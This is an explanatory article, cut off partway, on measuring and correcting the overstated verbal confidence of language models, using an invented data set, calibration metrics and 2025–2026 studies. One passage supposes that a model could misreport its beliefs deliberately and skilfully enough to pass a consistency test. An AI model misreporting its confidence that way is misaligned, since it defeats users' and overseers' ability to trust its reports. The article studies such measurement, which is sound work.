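# Recovering What a Language Model Knows from Distorted Statements of Confidence

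## What it means to recover knowledge from a stated confidence

A user can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how sure it is that its answer is right. The reply, which may be a probability, a score out of 100 or a phrase such as "almost certain", is the model's stated confidence. Most researchers call it verbal or verbalized confidence. It is the easiest signal of reliability for an outsider to get, since many companies do not expose the probabilities their models compute over words. The numbers are usually too high, often in a consistent way. For example, a model may state 95% confidence for answers that are right only 80% of the time. Recovering what the model knows means using these numbers to derive more trustworthy estimates.

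Whether knowledge can be recovered from a stated confidence depends on the kind of error. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees high is still useful because its owner can subtract ten, but one stuck at 20 degrees is useless, even in a house where the average temperature is 20. Language models provide examples of both. In March and April 2026, Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave each of 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer the higher confidence about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. For Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

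*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam set, more than 98% of the confidence scores from Google's Gemma 4 31B were exactly 100. Yet the same model reached 77% on Cacioli's comparison, which used different questions and a different prompt. Whether a model's scores are stuck at one value can therefore depend on the questions and the prompt, so anyone who wants to use the scores has to check them on the questions and wording they intend to use.

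### From evidence to a stated number

A language model produces a stated confidence in two steps. It first forms a belief from the evidence, which is everything available to it that bears on whether the answer is right: the question, the answer itself, and the facts that training left in its weights. The belief is the probability of being right that the model would act on or that its internal state encodes, whether or not it ever appears in text. A report function, a rule that is usually unknown, then turns the belief into a number. The belief may be too high for the evidence, or the report function may inflate a sound belief, round it or flatten it. If answers stated with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, those figures alone don't show which step caused the error.

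Nobody observes the belief directly, so its existence is an assumption to test. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found some support for it in Gemma 3 27B. An evaluation of the answer appears in the model's internal activity at the line break after the answer, and reaches the position where the model outputs its rating only in later layers. When they replaced that activity for a high-confidence question with activity from a low-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. When they scrambled the answer and then restored the activity only at the line break, just part of the original confidence returned, so this may be one of several routes to the rating.

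Economists have measured report functions directly in people. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, paid 21 participants according to the accuracy of their probability judgments, then had each of them choose among gambles with known chances. These choices showed what number each participant would report for a given belief. One participant would report 62.5% for a belief of 60% and 77.5% for a belief of 70%, so by interpolation a report of 70% corresponds to a belief of 65%. The same participant would report 100% for any belief between 90% and 100%. Beliefs in that range can't be told apart from the report, so Sonnemans and Offerman could only assign the midpoint, 95%.

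Known gambles help less with a language model. A researcher can describe an urn of coloured balls in a prompt, but the model may not report its confidence about the urn by the same rule it uses for who wrote a novel. The researcher can instead assume a form for the report function. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, treat stated confidence as the hidden confidence multiplied by a bias factor, and estimate the factor by also asking the model about rival answers. Suppose a model states 60% confidence that an actor was born in 1980 and 60% that the year was 1990. If those were the only candidates, the total of 120% would imply a factor of 1.2 and a hidden confidence of 50% in each. This calculation works only if the factor is about the same for all the candidates and the hidden confidences add up to one.

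### Three meanings of "what the model knows"

In the most practical sense, it means finding the probability that an answer is right, given the confidence the model stated. We can estimate this from questions with known answers by grouping the model's answers by stated confidence and calculating the fraction in each group that are right. This requires no theory of belief or of the report function, but it assumes that future questions will resemble the ones used for the estimate.

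Recovering knowledge can also mean recovering the model's own belief. Grading answers is not enough for this, because it cannot separate a mistaken belief from a distorted report. One approach is to compare what a model states with what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured the whole belief behind the decision, knowing the decision as well would not help predict the true diagnosis. A statistical test found that it did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though only slightly for the strongest models. Even if it had not helped, the stated probability could still have been distorted, since a model that misreported deliberately and skilfully could produce the same result.

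Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, went further and inferred the belief. They gave a model 16 different requests about each case, including probability estimates, bets and yes-or-no decisions, and tested whether one hidden number per case could account for all the responses. For the best models it largely could, and a single stated probability had over 90% of that number's power to predict the other responses. In weak models it had much less. Their statistical model assumes that the average stated probability equals the hidden belief, so it cannot by itself reveal whether a language model inflates every probability it states. Prompts that name a probability threshold for acting provide a partial check. The strongest models switched their decision near the instructed threshold, and weaker ones did not.

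Sampling a model's answer many times also requires assumptions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the model has to produce each answer at a rate that matches how strongly it believes that answer.

What a model believes can also differ from what is correct. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and later decide whether to commit to the answer or reply "I don't know". In most combinations of model and question set, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Even someone who perfectly recovered the disposition behind the decision could still be poor at predicting whether the answer was right.

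In the remaining sense, what a model knows is all the information about correctness in its internal state, whether or not the model uses it. Measuring this requires access to the model itself. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair each right candidate answer with each wrong one, and define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They scored candidate answers to about 1,700 questions using the probabilities that three open models from 2024 assigned to text, and again using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the probe, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.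 The comparison did not include stated confidence, which had done worse in early trials. Training a probe also requires labelled questions, and Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels add outside information, which makes it hard to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

In small models these quantities can differ widely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, probe readings and agreement among repeated answers in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Raw stated confidence was almost unrelated to the other signals, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.09, while the probes and the repeated answers agreed moderately with each other in most settings. Smolin and Wilder found coherence in stronger models, so this result may not hold for every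 model.

### An invented data set and the basic measures

The calculations from here on use one small, invented data set with round numbers and a pattern of overconfidence that is common in real models. In it, a model answers 1,000 labelled questions and gives one of four confidence values with each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
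| 90% | 300 | 195 | 105 | 65% |
| 80% | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| 60% | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| All (mean confidence 89.5%) | 1,000 | 685 | 315 | 68.5% |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The invented model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 15 percentage points at the top of the table and by 30 at the bottom. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. With one bin per stated value, ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.21. Because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin here, ECE equals overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, or 89.5% less 68.5%.

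Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random right answer gets a higher value than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination. The figures of 81% and 50% from Cacioli's atlas were AUROCs. The table has 685 right answers and 315 wrong ones, which make 685 × 315 = 215,775 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher number in 110,075 pairs and the two tie in 66,625, so AUROC is (110,075 + 33,312.5) / 215,775, or about 0.66. Nearly a third of the pairs tie because the model uses only four numbers.

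A confidence signal can have good discrimination or good calibration without the other. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine a participant who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This participant has perfect discrimination and terrible calibration, but the calibration is easy to repair. Good calibration without discrimination is more misleading. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) describes a Model A that attaches 90% to everything and is right 90% of the time, and a Model B that attaches 95% to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones, with 80% accuracy. ECE is zero for A and 0.16 for B, but only B's numbers can be used to tell which answers to trust.

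Real models can come close to Model A. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven small models. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, with an ECE of only 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.509. Shen also proves that a strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the confidence values in the same order. Such a correction would help the participant with the 99s, but it would not make Gemma's stated confidence any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

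The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. An answer at 95% adds 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The average over the table is 0.244. Attaching 68.5% to every answer would score 0.216, so the invented numbers, taken at face value, do worse than a constant even though they carry information about which answers are right. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and a standard formula splits it into parts.

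The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. Answers stated at 95% but right 80% of the time are overstated by about 1.56 in log-odds. For the other rows the overstatement is 1.58, 1.39 and 1.25. The error in percentage points doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but in log-odds it stays roughly constant. On this scale, the invented model is close to the thermometer that reads high by a fixed amount. This is why most recalibration maps, the functions that turn a stated confidence into an estimated probability of being right, are straight lines in log-odds.

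Anyone working with real stated confidences should first check that they carry information about whether the answers are right, because no correction can help if they don't. The next steps are to measure the bias, check whether it is regular enough to predict, and fit a correction on labelled questions. The correction won't recover everything. In the table, 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones all have a stated confidence of 95%, so no function of that number can tell them apart. Separating them requires finer or repeated reports, or a different signal, such as the probability the model's output layer gives to its answer, the agreement among repeated samples, or a probe.

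## How language models come to state the wrong confidence

Stated confidence can go wrong in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy. Some of the errors are easiest to describe in log-odds. Let s be a stated confidence and p the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Suppose a straight line relates the two:

log-odds(s) = a + b × log-odds(p)

Here a shifts the level, and b stretches the scale if it is above 1 or compresses it if it is below 1. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The table gives the confidence a model would state in three distorted cases.

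| Share right | Shifted up (a = 1.5, b = 1) | Compressed (a = 0, b = 0.5) | Stretched (a = 0, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 33% | 6% |
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 67% | 94% |
| 95% | 99% | 81% | 99.7% |

A model with an upward shift overstates its confidence in every answer. A compressed scale keeps stated confidence too close to 50%, and a stretched scale pushes it too far towards 0 or 100%. For the invented model from the previous section, a line through the top and bottom rows of the table has a = 1.4 and b = 1.1, so the distortion is mostly a shift.

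Anyone who knows a and b can undo these errors by subtracting a and dividing by b, without changing the order of the answers. But a correction must be able to make the kind of change the error requires. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several corrections for Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The raw ECE was 0.568. Rescaling alone, which cannot move a number from above 50% to below it, reduced this only to 0.302. A correction that could also shift the level reduced it to 0.008.

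Even when a model's stated confidence is shifted far from its actual success rate, it can still rank problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. In August 2026 the model gave a probability of success for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its mean forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%), a gap of about 2.6 in log-odds. Still, it solved 3 of the 8 problems it had put at 80–89% and only 2 of the 42 it had put at 50–59%, and the AUROC of its forecasts was 0.71. With only nine successes, this ranking result is uncertain. The selection of problems also probably widened the gap, since a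 list chosen for high estimates will include many that are too high.

A ceiling is harder to repair, because no correction can separate answers that share the same number. Models also tend to give the same few round numbers, which has a similar effect lower on the scale. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with a mean of 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was right on 95% of the 97 answers it rated 90 or above, and on 65% of the 20 it rated in the eighties. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and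 its accuracy.

Stated confidence may also depend on something other than whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that tended to state 95% on multiple-choice tests when the answer it had worked out was among the options. When that answer was missing, the model picked the closest option and stated 85%. This cue is sensible because an answer missing from the list must be wrong, but open questions have no list, so a correction fitted on multiple-choice questions may fail on them. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding remarks such as criticism or approval to a prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities the model computed for its answers. A correction based only on the stated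 number cannot account for a cue that changes between questions or prompts, so the researcher has to hold the cue fixed, include it in the correction or use another signal.

### The direction of the error depends on the task

Language models usually state too much confidence on factual questions, but the same model can state too little on other kinds of questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 newly written multiple-choice questions. These included spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of single words from well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

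Claude Opus 4.6 understated its accuracy on all four types of question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions but slightly underconfident on the unanswerable ones. On the unanswerable questions, models tended to state 25%, the success rate of blind guessing among four options, although they guessed right more often than that. A single downward correction fitted to Flash-Lite's confidence on all the questions would make its confidence on the unanswerable ones less accurate.

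When a model forecasts an event, it gives the probability that the event will happen, rather than the probability that its answer is right, so overconfidence means going too far from 50% in either direction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that combines several model estimates, describes the opposite error. Moving the system's forecasts further from 50% improved their Brier score. Averaging may partly explain this, because it pulls forecasts that disagree towards the middle.

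### What instruction tuning changes

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot partly through instruction tuning, which trains it further to follow requests and converse. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, then asked it how likely that answer was to be right. Average stated confidence was higher after tuning in all nine comparisons. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

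In that case the rise improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.330 to 0.085, because the base model had been understating its accuracy. On MMLU, a harder set of exam questions, a similar rise turned underconfidence into overconfidence, and ECE went up from 0.166 to 0.237. Llama's average confidence barely depended on difficulty at either stage. It was between 46% and 50% on all three question sets before tuning and between 90% and 92% afterwards, while accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%. Tuning seems to have moved this model from one default level of confidence to another. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was underconfident on commonsense questions, stating 39% on average but answering with 82.5% accuracy.

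Averages like these do not show whether stated confidence still varies sensibly from question to question. To examine this, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence in 30 models with token-based confidence, the probability the output layer gives to the chosen answer relative to the other options. They first averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt. Across these combinations, the correlation was a weak 0.26 in base models and almost exactly zero in instruction-tuned ones. One reason is that both measures are often bunched near the top of the scale in tuned models, which leaves little variation to correlate.

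Within each combination, the question-by-question correlation averaged only 0.135. It was slightly higher for tuned models than for base models, 0.17 against 0.12, though the difference could be due to chance. Tuned models had clearly worse ECE, at 0.287 against 0.191. Proskurina and colleagues found a more mixed pattern, with ECE lower after tuning in six of their nine comparisons, largely because their base models had often been underconfident. Neither result implies that tuning destroys the information in stated confidence. Token-based confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness, so a stated number can correlate weakly with it and still be useful.

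Training can also reduce the error if it rewards accurate probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training a forecasting model with proper scoring rules, which give the highest average reward to an honest probability. On 965 questions not used in training, every trained version had a lower Brier score and ECE than the original model.

### How the number is produced

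Three groups of researchers have traced how models arrive at a stated confidence, and their accounts only partly agree.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model evaluates its answer immediately or only when it has to give a rating. Their swap experiments in Gemma 3 27B had suggested that the model stores an evaluation at the line break after the answer. They then blocked connections that carry information from one position in the text to another. With a short prompt, blocking the connections from the question and answer to the rating position changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking those from an irrelevant position. Blocking the connections from the line break to the rating position changed about 21%. Blocking those from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, and this effect appeared at earlier layers. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer as soon as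 it is complete and retrieve that evaluation later.

The stored evaluation reflects more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. The line break also played a distinct role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. But blocking one route changed only a minority of ratings, so other routes may contribute. The account explains when the model forms its confidence rating but not why the rating is too high. The inflation could arise in the stored evaluation or in the report function.

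Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of the inflated confidence in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one, and kept the cases where this made the model much less inclined to give a high rating. They then traced this difference to the model's internal components and found that most of it ran through a small circuit. The circuit was concentrated in the middle and late layers and was largely the same across question sets. Each model has more than 500,000 possible connections between components, and removing the 3,000 most important eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones.

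Weakening the circuit's ten main components during the rating also improved calibration. With the best strength for each dataset, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 on PopQA and from 0.171 to 0.074 on MMLU. A lower ECE alone doesn't show that the new ratings separate right from wrong answers any better.

The circuit does not appear to detect errors. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen2.5-3B answered "architect", but the right answer was "politician". Across many such questions, replacing the model's answer with another plausible but wrong one, such as "priest", or with an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", lowered the preference for high ratings about as much as replacing it with the right answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit sets the rating according to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. The circuit's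 origin remains unclear. Instruction tuning is a plausible source, but Zhao and colleagues studied only tuned models, with at most 7 billion parameters.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, concluded that stated confidence barely depends on the answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities of each possible confidence rating. For most pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly identical. In Llama and Mistral 7B, confidence stayed high even when they replaced the answer with blank padding. Confidence that doesn't depend on the answer may still reflect how hard the question is, but it cannot help a user choose between two candidate answers.

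Seo and colleagues then trained models to give different confidence ratings to right and wrong answers to the same question. On MMLU, which they had not used for training, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.69 and its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09. Telling the model to consider its answer had raised AUROC only to 0.53. After training, confidence fell when the answer was blank, so the ratings did depend more on the answer. But the training also directly rewarded higher ratings for right answers than for wrong ones, so the improvement does not prove that ignoring the answer had caused the overconfidence.

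Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of cases. Seo and colleagues found that the answer made a large difference in a minority of pairs, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected cases where it did. But this cannot explain why scrambling the answer drove high ratings down to the lowest category in Gemma 3 27B, while blank padding left them high in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. The models may work differently, or the two ways of hiding the answer may have different effects. Running all these tests on one model would help settle the question.

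### Whether reasoning first helps

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary instruction-tuned models of similar size, about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because the published results for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, are identical to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The overall pattern holds without those two models. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B, although their accuracy was almost the same.

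To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's chains of thought and asked the model for a new answer and confidence rating. Removing the passage in which the model discussed its own confidence raised ECE only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked raised ECE to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning. Removing hedges such as "maybe" made the overall confidence level less accurate, raising ECE to 0.109, but improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. Without the hedges, the model almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and most of its answers at 65% were wrong.

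*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested the same R1-Distill model on 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned. Its AUROC was 0.56 without reasoning and reached 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, but this does not fully explain the higher AUROC. On questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

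Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no reliable hidden confidence to read out and can judge its certainty only after generating alternatives. They report that a separate model could reconstruct similar ratings from the chain of thought alone. This shows that the text contains the signal, but the original model may have had some of it before writing the text. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is well above chance, and Kumaran and colleagues measured 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B when they told it to give only a rating.

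More reasoning does not always help. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from forcing reasoning models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, its Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Reasoning also does not remove the tendency to state high numbers. R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%, and on a harder set of factual questions, where only 49% of its answers were right, its ECE was still 0.195.

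## Checking whether the stated numbers carry information

Taken at face value, the invented model's stated confidence has a Brier score of 0.244, which is worse than the 0.216 it would get by always stating 68.5%. A poor score can come from a distorted scale, which a correction can repair, or from numbers unrelated to which answers are right, which no correction can make informative. Splitting the score into parts separates these two causes.

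### Splitting the Brier score

Weather forecasters use this formula:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability error

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) defines the three terms. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.685 × 0.315 = 0.2158. It equals the score of the constant forecast and does not depend on stated confidence. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each stated value and the overall accuracy. It is zero if answers are right equally often at every stated value, whether 60% or 95%. Reliability error is the average squared difference between each stated value and the accuracy at that value.

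*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the formula in two steps. It first groups the answers by stated confidence, which splits the score into the variance of the outcomes within the groups and the reliability error. It then rewrites the variance within the groups as the total variance of the outcomes (the uncertainty) minus the variance between the group averages (the resolution).

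| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Share right | Resolution | Reliability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00661 | 0.01125 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.00037 | 0.01875 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.00513 | 0.01350 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00741 | 0.00450 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.685 | 0.0195 | 0.0480 |

For example, the top row adds 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.685)² to resolution and 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.80)² to reliability error. The total score is 0.2158 − 0.0195 + 0.0480 = 0.2443. Perfect recalibration would replace 95% with 80%, 90% with 65%, and so on. This would remove the reliability error and lower the score to 0.1963, which beats the constant forecast.

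Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error. The invented model's stated numbers don't meet this condition, but someone who can recalibrate them only needs their resolution to be above zero. Most of the resolution comes from the low numbers. The 50 answers stated at 60% supply 38% of it, while the 300 stated at 90% supply almost none because their accuracy is close to the average. If a model rarely states a low number, it may therefore take a large test to show that its numbers carry information.

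### Measuring the information in bits

Mutual information measures the same thing on a different scale. It is the amount by which knowing the stated confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The measure of uncertainty here is entropy, which for an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Before seeing the stated confidence, the uncertainty about an answer from the invented model is H(0.685) = 0.899 bits. After seeing it, the average uncertainty is

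0.5 × H(0.80) + 0.3 × H(0.65) + 0.15 × H(0.50) + 0.05 × H(0.30) = 0.835 bits

The mutual information is the difference, about 0.064 bits, or 7% of the original uncertainty.

For comparison, Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, analyzes a person who judged the tilt of a faint striped pattern 998 times and was right 855 times. Dayan split the person's confidence ratings into high and low at about the most informative point. The person was right on 415 of the 420 high-confidence judgments and 440 of the 578 low-confidence ones. The split ratings removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a judgment was right, or 16%. Low shares like these are normal, because a signal reaches 100% only if it identifies every error.

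Mutual information does not depend on what the numbers mean. As Dayan points out, it would stay the same if someone used "high confidence" for likely errors and "low confidence" for likely successes. It should therefore be used alongside AUROC, which falls below 0.5 when correct answers tend to get lower stated confidence than errors.

No function of the stated confidence alone can carry more information about correctness than the stated confidence itself. This is the data-processing inequality. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that processing a forecast can never raise its resolution under any strictly proper scoring rule, a family that includes the Brier score. Each of these rules has its own version of resolution, which for the logarithmic rule is the mutual information. Replacing each stated number with the true success rate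 at that number gives the best average score of any forecast derived from the stated numbers.

For the invented model, then, no recalibration map can carry more than 0.064 bits or achieve a long-run Brier score below 0.1963. A map that sent both 95% and 90% to the same value would reduce the information to 0.048 bits. These limits do not apply to a correction that also uses the question's topic or a second stated confidence, because these can add information.

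### Why small samples exaggerate the information

In a small sample, accuracy will differ between stated values by luck even if the numbers are meaningless, and the formula counts those differences as information. With k different stated values and n answers, meaningless numbers will appear to carry about (k − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits on average. For four values, this is a negligible 0.002 bits with 1,000 answers, but 0.022 bits with 100 answers, a third of the information the invented model's numbers really carry. With 20 values and 100 answers, it is about 0.14 bits, more than twice what they really carry.

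Estimates of resolution also tend to be too high. Siegert ran 100 simulations of 250 forecasts, with each forecast taking one of six values. The true resolution was 0.029, but the estimates averaged 0.032. A standard correction removed most of the excess.

Shuffling corrects for the bias in mutual information without a formula. The researcher keeps the stated numbers in place, randomly reassigns the right and wrong marks to them, and recalculates the mutual information. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what results to expect if the stated numbers carried no information, given the same stated values and the same accuracy. Subtracting the average shuffled result from the original result removes most of the bias. The fraction of shuffles that match or exceed the original result shows how easily chance could have produced it. With 100 answers and four stated values, about one shuffle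 in 20 would exceed 0.056 bits, so a measured 0.064 bits would be barely distinguishable from chance.

### What one large study found, and what a marking error did to it

Cacioli applied these methods to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the study that describes Models A and B. The models answered 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the signal, instead of stated confidence, and sorted these averages into eight bins. Cacioli used 2,000 shuffles to correct each estimate.

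| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Information share, TriviaQA | Information share, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The table shows results at a temperature of 1. The information share is the mutual information divided by the entropy of correctness, the same calculation that gave 7% for the invented model. Even the lowest share on TriviaQA was useful. Keeping only the half of Gemma's answers with the highest token probability raised accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1%, and the same rule raised the base Llama model's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%. Among subjects, science and technology had the lowest share in all four models.

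These figures are not direct evidence about stated confidence. Token probability varies continuously, while stated numbers cluster at a few values, so the two can carry quite different amounts of information in the same model.

The study also shows that marking errors can distort the results. Its earlier versions reported that ranking the four models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. The automatic marker had rejected many right answers because they were inside longer sentences. A check against 1,200 human judgments showed that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the marker, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points and its information share on TriviaQA fell from 0.328, the highest of the four, to 0.206. On Natural Questions its share fell from 0.243 to 0.085. The rank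 correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA, which means little with four models, and was zero on Natural Questions.

The marker had probably made Mistral's token probabilities look more informative than they were. If long answers tend to have a different average token probability from short ones, a marker that rejects long answers makes token probability look like a good predictor of errors. Marking errors that are unrelated to confidence reduce the measured information. If a marker got one in ten of the invented model's answers wrong at random, the measured information would fall from 0.064 to 0.039 bits. The corrected study still contains some marking errors. A further human check, covering seven models, found that 18% of the answers the new marker rejected were right.

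Faulty handling of the confidence values can do similar damage. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) retracts a finding that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. In one part of the test, R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions, and the software recorded each refusal as a confident error. In the 33-model atlas, 980 of the 1,500 confidence values for GPT-oss-120B were a default of 50 that the software filled in when it could not find a number.

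### The dispute over meta-d′

A model's confidence may track correctness poorly because the model uses its evidence badly or because it has little evidence to use. AUROC and the information share do not separate these cases. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers often use a measure called meta-d′ to tell them apart.

It comes from signal detection theory, a model of choices between two alternatives. Suppose a person has to say whether a pattern tilts left or right. Each pattern produces an internal impression that varies from trial to trial, following one bell curve for left tilts and another for right tilts. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures how well the person can tell the tilts apart. Someone who answers "right" for 84% of the right tilts and 16% of the left tilts has a d′ of about 2.

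An ideal observer would base confidence on the same impression, and would be more confident the farther it lies from the boundary between the two answers. For any d′, the theory predicts how well such an observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ reverses the calculation. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the person gave. Dividing meta-d′ by the true d′ gives a ratio, which is 1 if the ratings use all the evidence behind the choice and lower if they use only part of it.

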